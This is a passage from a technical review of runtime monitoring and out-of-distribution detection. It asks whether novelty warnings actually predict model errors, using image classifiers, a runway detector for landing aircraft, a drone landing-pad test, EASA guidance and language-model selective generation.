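These percentages assume that half of the inputs are unfamiliar. As before, let u be the share of unfamiliar inputs, a the model's error rate on them and b its error rate on familiar inputs. A perfect novelty detector then has a recall of

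$$R = \frac{u\,a}{u\,a + (1-u)\,b}$$

and a precision of a. For new classes a is 1, so the recall depends only on the mix and on how often the model errs on familiar inputs. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, report those error rates for the same data sets and networks. They are 7% or 8% for CIFAR-10, 27% for CIFAR-100, and 11% or 12% for SVHN. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, the formula gives a recall of about 0.93 for CIFAR-10, 0.79 for CIFAR-100 and 0.90 for SVHN. The median over the 18 new-class scenarios would be 0.90, which fits the published result.

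Other mixes give very different figures:

| Share of inputs from new classes | Recall, 7% error on familiar inputs | Recall, 27% error on familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The published recall therefore depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the experimenters added. If a program's users seldom upload unfamiliar images, even a perfect novelty detector would miss most errors.

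A defender of novelty detection can reply that the missed errors are all on familiar inputs, which the detector isn't supposed to flag. Jaeger and colleagues, who otherwise share the criticism, accept this point for new-class shift. They propose removing errors on familiar inputs from the test when comparing how well detectors handle that shift, because those errors would blur the comparison. Under that rule, the perfect detector catches every remaining error, so the objection no longer applies.

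The rule makes sense for comparing detectors, but it leaves out how often answers without a warning are wrong. If the detector is perfect, every input that gets no warning is familiar, so the error rate among those answers is b, whatever the mix of familiar and novel inputs. For the CIFAR-100 networks, 27% of the answers shown without a warning would be wrong. The warnings would be fully reliable under new-class shift, where novelty implies error, but many would be needless under covariate shift.

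### Better models make more of the warnings needless

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, arrived at the same idea as model scope and applied it to ImageNet. They measured how often different networks correctly label altered or unusual pictures of the ImageNet classes. If a perfect novelty detector flagged all of these pictures, the same percentages would be the share of needless warnings:

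| Pictures of known classes | ResNet-50 | CLIP, ResNet-50 | CLIP, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 72.4% | 59.5% | 75.8% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 35.5% | 59.6% |
| Artistic and other renditions | 36.2% | 60.6% | 87.7% |
| Photographs chosen for fooling a network | 0.0% | 22.8% | 70.7% |

The photographs in the last row are all outside the scope of the ordinary ResNet-50, so it would be right to warn about each one. With the largest CLIP model, seven in ten of those warnings would be needless. If a developer upgrades the model but keeps the rule "warn about anything unfamiliar", the warnings become less informative.

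Real detectors partly adapt to the model, because they use its outputs or features. When Averly and Chao set the softmax threshold to pass 95% of familiar images, it also passed 71.6% of the renditions with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 92.3% with the CLIP version. The second figure would be a worse score on a novelty benchmark, although the CLIP model was right more often and needed fewer warnings. The threshold was still much too lenient. The CLIP model got 39.4% of the renditions wrong, but the detector flagged only 7.7% of all renditions, so it missed at least four-fifths of the errors.

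*ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which introduced the data set of that name, reports that all seven detectors in its comparison rejected many more correctly classified images under covariate shift than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Raising the threshold to catch new classes would therefore also produce warnings on altered images that the model labels correctly.

Some researchers think a warning can be needed even when the answer is correct. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts make the task ill-posed, and that a system should discard its predictions in such cases. If overexposure has erased the dog from a photograph, a network that answers "dog" was probably lucky, and a user shouldn't rely on it next time. Under model scope, a lucky answer still counts as correct. But lucky guessing leads to low accuracy over many similar images,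 so the objection is much weaker for the renditions that CLIP labels correctly 88% of the time.

### Ranking real monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues also tested whether researchers can at least use novelty benchmarks to choose the best monitor. They ran six monitors on the 54 scenarios and compared them in pairs, first by how well they detected unfamiliar images and then by how well they detected the network's errors.

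The two comparisons ranked the monitors differently. The clearest example is Outside-the-Box, which records the range of each feature in a class's training images and flags any new image that falls outside the ranges for its predicted class. It had the highest recall of any monitor for detecting errors, but not for detecting unfamiliar images. The benefits of ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before another method computes its score, were also clearer when the target was errors. A developer who chose a monitor from the novelty ranking could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

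These results suggest fitting a monitor only to the training images that the network classifies correctly. Developers normally use all of them. The ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these tend to be outliers, and a single outlier can stretch the range that Outside-the-Box accepts as normal. When Guérin and colleagues left them out, the average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimals, though a slight loss was statistically significant. The improvement is small, but the change takes almost no extra work. They tested it only on Outside-the-Box because that monitor doesn't need a threshold.

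For the other monitors, they chose the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall on each test. A developer can't do this before release, because it requires knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive and which answers will be wrong. Dang and colleagues measured how much this knowledge matters. For each type of unfamiliar input, they chose thresholds with and without examples of that type, using four monitors with each of the three data sets and two networks.

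Thresholds worked best when developers chose them using examples of the problem the system would later face. Adding eight other types of unfamiliar input instead was not a reliable substitute, because their scores varied so widely that the best threshold for the mixture often suited none of them. When developers did not know what problem to expect, they did better using only familiar images and maximising the geometric mean of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct answers passed. The choice of measure also mattered. When Dang and colleagues maximised F1, which combines precision and recall, the threshold rejected every input in 116 of 864 experiments.

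### Novelty scores against plain confidence

The natural alternative to a novelty score for catching errors is the model's own confidence, usually measured as the maximum softmax probability. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two on the same errors in 2022. They used each score to rank a model's answers, rejected the most suspicious ones, and measured the error rate among the rest, averaged over all possible thresholds. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the average error rate was 1.4% with softmax confidence and 2.1% with the Mahalanobis distance, a novelty score. On corrupted images, the rates were 6.9% and 8.3%. The gap was widest, at 7.0% and 15.8%, on unseen kinds of a known category, such as a new species of ape for a model that only has to answer "ape".

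The Mahalanobis distance did better than softmax on some new classes. When the unfamiliar images came from TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, its average error rate was 22.2%, compared with 25.5% for softmax. But none of the tested methods from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the full range of shifts. Averly and Chao likewise found that softmax confidence was generally best at detecting errors on familiar and covariate-shifted images, though no method was clearly best for new classes. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) also reports that softmax matched or beat newer detectors when the evaluation took the model's own predictions into account.

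Some older comparisons may have understated how well the softmax score detects errors. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round a very high probability to exactly 1, which erases the differences between confident answers. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this happened to 82% of a vision transformer's answers on CIFAR-10. Using 64-bit numbers instead raised the AUROC for distinguishing its correct and incorrect answers from 0.859 to 0.949.

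Newer detectors have not changed the result for covariate shift. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 19 existing scores on ImageNet networks, using corrupted images, renditions and the photographs chosen for fooling a network. In this table, AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a random correct one:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
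|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

With ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance tended to be larger for correct answers than for wrong ones. The relative version was no better than guessing on that network but did much better on the other two. Even the strongest scores based only on features trailed softmax by about 0.02 to 0.03.

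Their own method, CANARY, looks for information about errors that softmax leaves out. Shin and Kim found that most feature distances largely measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which softmax already measures. They therefore remove the 512 directions in which the training features vary most. In the remaining directions, they measure the distance from a new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class. Like Guérin and colleagues, they fit the method only on correctly classified training images. They then convert confidence and distance into percentiles and combine them:

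$$S = w \ln s_{\text{confidence}} + (1-w) \ln s_{\text{distance}}$$

A lower percentile is more suspicious in both cases. The best weight w ranged from 0.95 on networks with good confidence scores to 0.70 on EfficientNet-B4. Suppose an answer has median confidence, but its distance is more unusual than that of 99% of correct answers. With a weight of 0.95, the unusual distance lowers the answer's rank only as much as a drop in confidence from the 50th to the 41st percentile would. With a weight of 0.70, it lowers the rank as much as a drop to the 9th percentile would.

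CANARY's AUROC matched or beat softmax's in 379 of 385 comparisons and was never more than 0.0002 lower. Adding this kind of novelty signal was safe on these tests, but the average gain was less than 0.01 on all three networks in the table. Gains were largest where softmax was weak and on natural shifts such as renditions. CANARY can't help when an image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

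All of the images in that test belonged to known classes, which favours confidence scores. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave novelty detectors a better chance by counting both mistakes on known-class images and answers to new-class images as errors. Much as Jaeger and colleagues had, they calculated the average error rate among accepted answers, using DeiT-B, an ImageNet transformer. On near OOD inputs, the rate was 24.1% for softmax and 25.2% for Mahalanobis distance. On far ones, it was 9.8% for softmax and 9.9% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis distance had no advantage on its own, even though the larger near OOD set contains more images than the known-class test set.

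Using both scores helped more. Li, Sha and colleagues accepted an answer only if it passed one threshold for novelty and another for confidence. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to softmax lowered the average error rate from 9.8% to 7.7% on far inputs, but only from 24.1% to 22.6% on near ones. These figures overstate the benefit of combining the scores, because they come from the pair of thresholds that worked best on the test data, so the combination could not do worse than softmax alone.

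They also ran a more realistic test with a CIFAR-100 classifier, choosing the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set and applying them to handwritten digits. The F1 score for accepting correct answers was 24.4 with confidence alone, 24.9 with ReAct alone and 26.0 with both. If they had known that the unfamiliar inputs would be digits, they could have chosen the best pair of thresholds and scored 31.9.

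## A runway detector for landing aircraft

Most of the tests so far used photographs of everyday things, where a wrong label rarely does much harm, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a task in which an error could be fatal. A camera on a landing aircraft photographs the ground ahead, a neural network draws a box around the runway, and a program works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. Guérin, Delmas and their colleagues attached three monitors to the network and counted how many of its errors each caught.

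### One network, three monitors

The network is YOLOv5-n, a small version of a widely used object detector. Its training images come from LARD, a collection of synthetic landing pictures made with Google Earth Studio. The researchers discarded about 36% of the images because these showed the runway from outside the intended approach path, then trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways.

An operating-condition monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the system's operational design domain, the range of conditions it was designed for. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than four degrees to either side. Its roll, pitch and turn must also stay within limits. A GPS receiver and motion sensors could supply all these values in flight. The specification also requires clear daylight, good weather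 and an unobstructed runway, but the data set doesn't record the weather, so the monitor can't check it.

The novelty monitor reduces each image to four numbers: its brightness, colour saturation, entropy (which is low when contrast is low) and amount of edge detail. For each number, the researchers fitted a curve to the values in the training images and marked off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor flags an image if any of its four numbers is extreme.

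The internal-feature monitor is related to Outside-the-Box, described earlier. For each detected runway, it checks the features in the network's last layer before the output. It learns its accepted ranges only from correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues suggested.

The researchers count only the monitor that checks the image itself as out-of-distribution detection. They would classify softmax and Mahalanobis scores with the internal-feature monitor, because an unusual feature can come from an unusual image or from the network's error in processing an ordinary one.

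### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The network's answer counts as wrong if it misses the runway, marks something that isn't one, or draws a box that doesn't closely match the true one. The area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, must be at least 0.7, while most applications require only 0.5. For example, if a box is 100 pixels wide and the network places it 20 pixels too far to the right, the ratio is 80/120, or 0.67, and the answer is wrong.

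Three measures describe what a monitor does with n images:

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{wrong and flagged}}{n}, \qquad \text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong and not flagged}}{n}, \qquad \text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{right and flagged}}{n}$$

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. The safety gain and the availability cost add up to the share of images flagged. The paper doesn't report lift, but we can calculate it from these measures:

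$$\text{Lift} = \frac{\text{safety gain}}{\text{safety gain} + \text{availability cost}} \div (\text{safety gain} + \text{residual hazard})$$

### Ordinary landing images

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. It got 20.2% of them wrong. (The paper also gives a recall of 0.781, which would mean that the network missed 21.9% of the runways, since each image shows exactly one. It doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to matter here.) The last two columns of the table are our own arithmetic:

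| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among flagged | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 1.1 |
| Novelty | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 1.1 |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 1.9 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 1.2 |

The novelty monitor flagged about 422 images, and the network was wrong on 91 of them. Flagging 422 images at random would have caught about 85 errors, so the monitor's small advantage could be due to chance. A pilot who saw its warning would have learned almost nothing about whether the runway box was in the right place. The internal-feature monitor caught nearly as many errors, 88, with fewer than half as many needless flags.

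The novelty monitor also flagged more images than expected from its design. If the researchers marked off 1% at each end of each of the four curves, at most 8% of images resembling the training set should trigger a flag, but 19% of the test images did. The training images show only 22 runways, so images of 79 others may well differ from them in brightness or colour. The network apparently still worked despite most of those differences.

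Together, the three monitors flagged 41% of the images and 48% of the errors, only slightly better than flagging the same share of images at random. The network was wrong on 18% of the images that none of them flagged. The combined monitors caught almost as many errors as the sum of their separate catches, and the researchers take this as evidence that they complement one another. Monitors that flagged images at random would also rarely flag the same ones, which weakens that evidence.

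### Fog, blur and noise

Clean synthetic images are a hard test for a novelty monitor, because few of them look very unusual. The researchers therefore altered the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. They made the images brighter, put them out of focus, blurred them as if through frosted glass, added fog and added random noise. The changes stand for bad weather and difficult light as well as for faulty cameras. This table shows five of the 15 results, with the error rates among flagged images calculated as before:

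| Alteration | Error rate, all images | Share flagged by novelty monitor | Error rate among those | Error rate among images flagged for internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 22% | 40% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 30% | 47% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 31% | 36% |
| Strong brightening | 61% | 100% | 61% | 68% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 82% | 36% |

Under heavy noise, the network made errors on more than four in five images. The novelty monitor flagged every image, so it missed none of these errors. Novelty detection is meant to catch this kind of failure.

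Light fog had little effect on the network but doubled the share of images flagged. The network was wrong slightly less often on the flagged images than on the foggy images as a whole. In heavy fog, the monitor flagged nearly every image, and the network was correct on seven in ten of those it flagged.

Medium frosted blur had the opposite effect. It nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the novelty monitor flagged 19% of the blurred images, the same share as without blur. The blur probably smears the runway's outline while leaving the image's brightness, colours and amount of edges much the same, so the four numbers the monitor uses would hardly change.

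The novelty monitor's lift did not exceed 1.05 in any of the 15 tests. But this is weak evidence about its value, because every image in a given test had been altered in the same way. The monitor can be informative only when a system receives both altered and ordinary images.

The internal-feature monitor performed poorly on heavily noisy images, flagging just 13% of them. The network was wrong on 36% of the flagged images and 89% of the unflagged ones. A pilot who relied on the network whenever no flag appeared would have relied on it on the images where it was wrong most often. The researchers' explanation is that the monitor depends on the network's own features, so whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. Another, simpler reason may be that the monitor examines the features of detected runways, so it may have nothing to examine if noise keeps the network from detecting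 any.

### How often the camera fails

To estimate how useful the warnings would be in service, we can mix the results for ordinary and heavily noisy images in different proportions:

| Share of images with heavy noise | Error rate, all images | Error rate among novelty flags | Lift | Error rate among internal-feature flags | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 21% | 1.1 | 38% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 21% | 24% | 1.2 | 38% | 1.8 |
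| 10% | 26% | 44% | 1.7 | 37% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 51% | 72% | 1.4 | 37% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 82% | 82% | 1.0 | 36% | 0.4 |

With 10% noisy images, the novelty monitor flags 27% of all images. The safety gain is 0.9 × 0.041 + 0.1 × 0.816, or about 0.119, so the detector is wrong on 44% of the flagged images, compared with 26% of all images, which now makes the warning useful. The novelty monitor becomes more informative than the internal-feature monitor once about one image in fifteen is heavily noisy.

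The type of alteration matters as much as its frequency. If the 10% were lightly foggy images instead, the novelty monitor's lift would be about 1.05, no better than with ordinary images alone. To judge whether a novelty warning would help its pilots, an airline would therefore need to know how often its cameras fail and in what way.

### Rejecting images as a precaution

The novelty monitor rejects many images the network handles well, which the researchers defend as a precaution. The monitor is meant to find images that training may not have prepared the network for, even if the network handles them well. They add that fog and sensor noise are relatively rare in practice, so rejecting most of the affected images is acceptable.

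This is a reasonable answer for the corrupted images. If one landing in a hundred is foggy, rejecting every foggy image lowers availability by at most 1%. But the answer doesn't justify flagging ordinary images, which lowers availability by 15% however rare fog is. When 1% of images are heavily noisy, 95% of the warnings would be about ordinary images, as in the hospital that rarely sees children, and pilots would soon have good reason to ignore them.

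A looser threshold might solve much of this problem, because heavy noise changes an image so much that the monitor could probably flag it even with far wider limits. Suppose the monitor flagged all heavily noisy images and only 1% of ordinary ones, regardless of whether the network was right. In the 10% mixture, 77% of its flags would then fall on errors, a lift of 2.9. This is only a guess, since the paper reports results for one threshold. A looser threshold would also not help with medium frosted blur.

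The researchers conclude that availability with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical systems. With all three running, the system would withhold its answer on 41% of ordinary images, three quarters of which it had handled correctly. The researchers do not settle how much availability a landing system needs. Their test treats each image separately, but a real approach produces a stream of images, so a system could use the ones before and after to bridge a gap of one or two rejected images. That would not help if the runway itself looks unfamiliar or the whole approach is in fog, because the monitors would then keep flagging images until landing.

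The remaining errors are a bigger obstacle. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, the target for large transport aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A misplaced runway box isn't a catastrophe in itself, since a crew or another instrument may catch it, but a system that is wrong on 18% of the images it accepts would leave them many errors to catch.

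### What European guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) set out what it expects of such systems in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2). Its objectives are not law, and EASA describes them as preparation for later rules, but manufacturers can already use them to prepare for certification.

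EASA asks that a system be able to check that its inputs stay within the conditions for which its performance is guaranteed, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". A landing-path check covers the range, and a novelty monitor covers at least part of the distribution. EASA also asks that the system be able to check that its outputs stay within their performance limits, indicate how confident it is in them, and check that this confidence is high enough. The system should record all monitoring results.

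Two further objectives concern the user. Training and instructions should include procedures for responding to the monitors' output. The user should also receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. The concept paper recommends concise explanations when time is short, because a user may not be able to absorb a long one.

None of these objectives specifies how often a warning has to be right. The novelty monitor in the runway test checks the distribution of inputs, as the guidance calls for, but on ordinary images its flags are almost useless for predicting errors. A pilot can hardly use them to choose an appropriate corrective action. The guidance calls for more than novelty detection, and a system that combined novelty detection with a good measure of confidence could give a better warning.

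EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

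EASA also released a new version of the concept paper in June 2026. EASA (2026) still called it "Proposed Issue 03" in a conference paper that September. The new version extends to Level 3 systems (advanced automation). As Ryan notes, EASA expects some of these applications to run with the human user at a distance or absent. If nobody is there to read a warning, a flag has to start an automatic response, such as breaking off the landing, so every needless flag directly disrupts the flight.

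### A flight test with people on the landing pad

The four image properties in the runway experiment came from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, where researchers chose them after interviewing experts on machine perception. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on a six-rotor drone that stood in for an air taxi. An onboard network searched the camera images for people on the landing pad, so that the aircraft would not land on them. The tests used mannequins instead of people.

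The system was designed for heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second, and a camera pointing within ten degrees of straight down. Six of the twelve flights deliberately broke at least one of these limits, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The researchers then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand:

| Images | Precision | Recall |
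|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the operating conditions | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Across all flights, 26% of the network's detections were wrong, and it missed 49% of the mannequins. Within the operating conditions, 4% of its detections were wrong, and it missed 13% of the mannequins. Checking a few sensor readings therefore helped a lot in predicting errors here, whereas the equivalent monitor in the runway test had a lift of only 1.1.

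The size of the violations probably explains much of the difference. From 80 metres, a person covers about a quarter as many pixels as from 40 metres, so the task is much harder. In the runway test, many of the flagged images may have been only slightly outside the limits, where the network would work nearly as well as inside them. The drone results also depend on the choice of flights. An operator who rarely broke the limits would get few warnings and benefit much less from acting on them.

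Torens and colleagues tested novelty detection separately, by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens for the last flight. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed about the same, but the edge measure fell sharply. It was never above 0.01 with the tape and never below 0.1 without it, so any threshold between these values would have perfectly distinguished tape from no tape. This shows that the monitor can detect a badly blurred lens, though a milder blur might not leave such a gap. The paper doesn't report how many mannequins the network missed on that flight, so the test covers only the first of the three conditions for a useful warning.

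In the planned design, a light comes on when a monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many images the system has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can always see the camera picture and look for people in it. The researchers also suggest several warning levels, so that the pilot has time to react before the aircraft completely leaves its operating conditions.

The counter could be more useful than the light. The drone's computer processed up to 15 images per second, or 450 in 30 seconds. If a monitor flagged 19% of ordinary images, as in the runway test, the counter would show about 86 on an uneventful flight and the light would flicker constantly. With a very noisy camera, the counter would reach 450. A pilot could tell these two counts apart, even though a single flag means little. The typicality test described earlier similarly works far better on a batch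 of images than on one. However, consecutive images resemble one another, so the flags would come in bursts and the normal count would vary widely.

The flight test measured only the network and the monitors, so it did not show how pilots would react to the light or the counter. EASA points out that a warning about a malfunction does not raise a user's trust in the system. Experiments with people would be needed to show whether it lowers that trust by the right amount.

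### Checking for the parts of a runway

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, another 2026 proposal, looks more closely at what happens inside the network. It uses a vision transformer that marks the four corners of the runway. At a distance, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The median error on the test images was 1.9 pixels, but very large errors on a few images raised the mean to 4.4.

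The researchers broke down the network's features into 512 recurring patterns, using at most eight to describe any small patch of an image. Their images came from four sources that show the same kind of scene in different styles: a flight simulator and three collections of satellite or aerial views. They classified patterns that appeared about equally often in all four sources as content, and patterns concentrated in one or two as style. The content patterns they inspected responded to things like runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon. Content patterns accounted for about 82% of the network's reliance, measured by the weights of its final layer and how strongly each pattern was active.

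The monitor checks which patterns are present in the parts of the image that the network used for its answer. It computes

$$p(\text{in scope}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big)$$

where a_j is 1 if pattern j is present and 0 otherwise, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every β to be zero or positive. The monitor therefore starts out doubtful, and each pattern it finds can only make it less so. For example, if b is −3 and each relevant pattern adds 1.5, two patterns give a probability of 50% and four give 95%. In one version, the monitor used just 34 of the 512 patterns, about 78% of them content, and reached an AUROC of 0.96.

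That score comes from an easier task than catching the network's errors. The unfamiliar images were crops of the same pictures that left all four runway corners outside the frame, so the monitor had to tell pictures with a runway from pictures without one. An image that showed a runway counted as in scope even if the network misplaced the corners by 20 pixels. The result therefore can't be compared with the lift of the monitors in the other runway test, and it doesn't show whether the new monitor would have caught the errors that noise caused there.

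A network's reliance on content patterns is also a poor guide to its accuracy. A second network, trained from scratch rather than from a pretrained one, relied on them almost as much, at 80%, but its mean error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first.

The paper presents this monitor as a response to EASA's objective that a system build its own "situation representation", meaning its collected information about its surroundings, its own state and its user's state. EASA applies the objective to systems that collaborate with people and share decisions with them, so it would not cover a landing aid that only displays the runway's position. The features of one vision network are also at most part of such a representation, though a certification reviewer may still find it useful to see which parts of a runway the network relied on.

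## Language models, where unfamiliar wording and missing knowledge come apart

Unlike landing systems, language models seldom come with a list of the conditions they should work in, so it is harder to decide what text is unfamiliar to them. Li and colleagues tried the usual detectors on BART, a language model trained on a collection of sentence pairs called Multi-NLI. For each pair, BART decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of new pairs from the same collection.

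They then tested BART on pairs from two other collections and computed four confidence-based scores, with thresholds that passed 95% of familiar pairs. On SNLI, whose sentences all come from image captions, 95% to 96% of the pairs went unflagged, which is no better than flagging one pair in twenty at random. On QNLI, which comes from a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the unflagged share was 83% to 88% according to the paper's table, but more than 92% according to its text.

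Whether these misses matter depends on whether BART answered correctly, and Li and colleagues don't report its accuracy on either collection. The answer probably differs between the two. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so this is covariate shift and BART can still be right. A model doesn't need experience with captions to find the contradiction between a man playing guitar on a stage and the same man being asleep. If BART got 10% of the caption pairs wrong, and the flags were unrelated to its errors, about 855 of every 1,000 pairs would be answered correctly and not flagged. The benchmark would count all 855 as misses even though none of them would harm a user.

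QNLI uses a different task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. BART's three labels fit that task badly, so failing to flag a QNLI input is more likely to leave a user with a misleading answer.

### Perplexity and embedding distance

BART picks one of three labels in this test, but most language models write text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) adapted both common kinds of novelty score to models that summarize or translate text.

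Perplexity is the counterpart of softmax confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. For an input x and an output of T tokens y₁ to y_T,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)\right)$$

If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A high perplexity is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar input.

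Embedding distance is the counterpart of the Mahalanobis score. The network turns each input token into a vector, and the detector averages these vectors into one embedding of the whole text. There are no classes, so Ren and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to the embeddings of the training texts and measured how far a text's embedding was from it. They did the same for outputs. In a relative version, they subtracted the distance to a second bell curve. For inputs, they fitted this second curve to C4, a large collection of English web pages that represents text in general. A positive result means the text looks more like the general web than like the training data.

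They tested these scores on a summarizer fine-tuned on BBC news articles. The table gives the AUROC for telling BBC articles from five other kinds of text:

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publications | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Distance, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
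| Relative distance, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Relative distance, summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Classifier trained on BBC against C4, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The CNN and Daily Mail articles looked slightly more familiar than the BBC's own when measured by perplexity. This may be because the summarizer often wrote only "All images are copyrighted" when given a CNN article. A stock phrase like this is easy to predict word by word, so it probably has low perplexity even though it is useless as a summary. Measuring a summary's distance from the human-written summaries in the training data works better here, because a broken summary looks unlike them.

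Results varied more for a model that translates single sentences from English into French. The relative distance of the input scored 0.957 on sentences from the Koran and 0.969 on film subtitles, but only 0.389 on legal texts. No method scored above about 0.51 on legal texts, which shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set. Perplexity scored between 0.34 and 0.37 on medical texts, computing texts and subtitles, which is worse than guessing.

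### Withholding the worst outputs

A summarizer that refused every article from a newspaper it wasn't trained on would be of little use, since it can summarize many of them well. Ren and colleagues therefore proposed selective generation, in which the model shows an output only if a score predicts that it will be good enough. They tested this by having people rate the quality of summaries. Such ratings can show whether the flagged answers are worse than the others, which is the second condition for a useful warning.

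Perplexity alone was a reasonable guide to quality on familiar inputs but became unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Combining it with an embedding-based novelty score worked much better. Jaeger and colleagues had found that confidence was hard to beat for catching errors in image classifiers, but perplexity in a text generator can fail differently, because a fluent sentence about copyright can have low perplexity even when it has nothing to do with the input.

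The classifier in the last row of the table was the best novelty detector. It recognised CNN and Daily Mail articles almost perfectly, but gave them much the same scores as chat dialogues. Relative distance scored them between the BBC articles and the chat dialogues, closer to the BBC articles. Ren and colleagues thought this made relative distance better suited to selective generation, because a program can then accept a mild shift and reject a severe one.

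### What could be unfamiliar to a chat model

C4 made a good background because BBC articles differ from the web as a whole. A chat model has trained on much of the web, so the background resembles its training data, and little of what a person types will be far from all of that data.

A developer could define "familiar" more narrowly, as text that resembles the conversations from the last stages of training. A legal contract pasted into the chat would then be unfamiliar, even if earlier training had included thousands of contracts. The developer could also call a question familiar if its answer was in the training data. That is closer to what a user wants to know, but the distance between whole texts measures it poorly, because two questions can differ only in the name of a village and the training data may contain the answer to just one. A company that builds on another firm's model usually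 can't look at the training data to check.

### Plain questions about missing facts

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, so a model that answers 28.0 is wrong. The question is in plain technical English, so a detector that scores its wording is unlikely to flag it. By contrast, a child's question, "how meny legz duz a spidder hav", is improbable text because most of its words are misspelled, but a current chat model will easily answer "eight".

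If such a detector flags the spider question and passes the coke question, its warnings can fall on the answers that are less likely to be wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions are badly spelled, and the model gets two of those wrong, along with 90 of the other 900. If the detector flags exactly the badly spelled questions, the model's error rate on flagged questions is 2%, compared with 9.2% overall, a lift of about 0.2.

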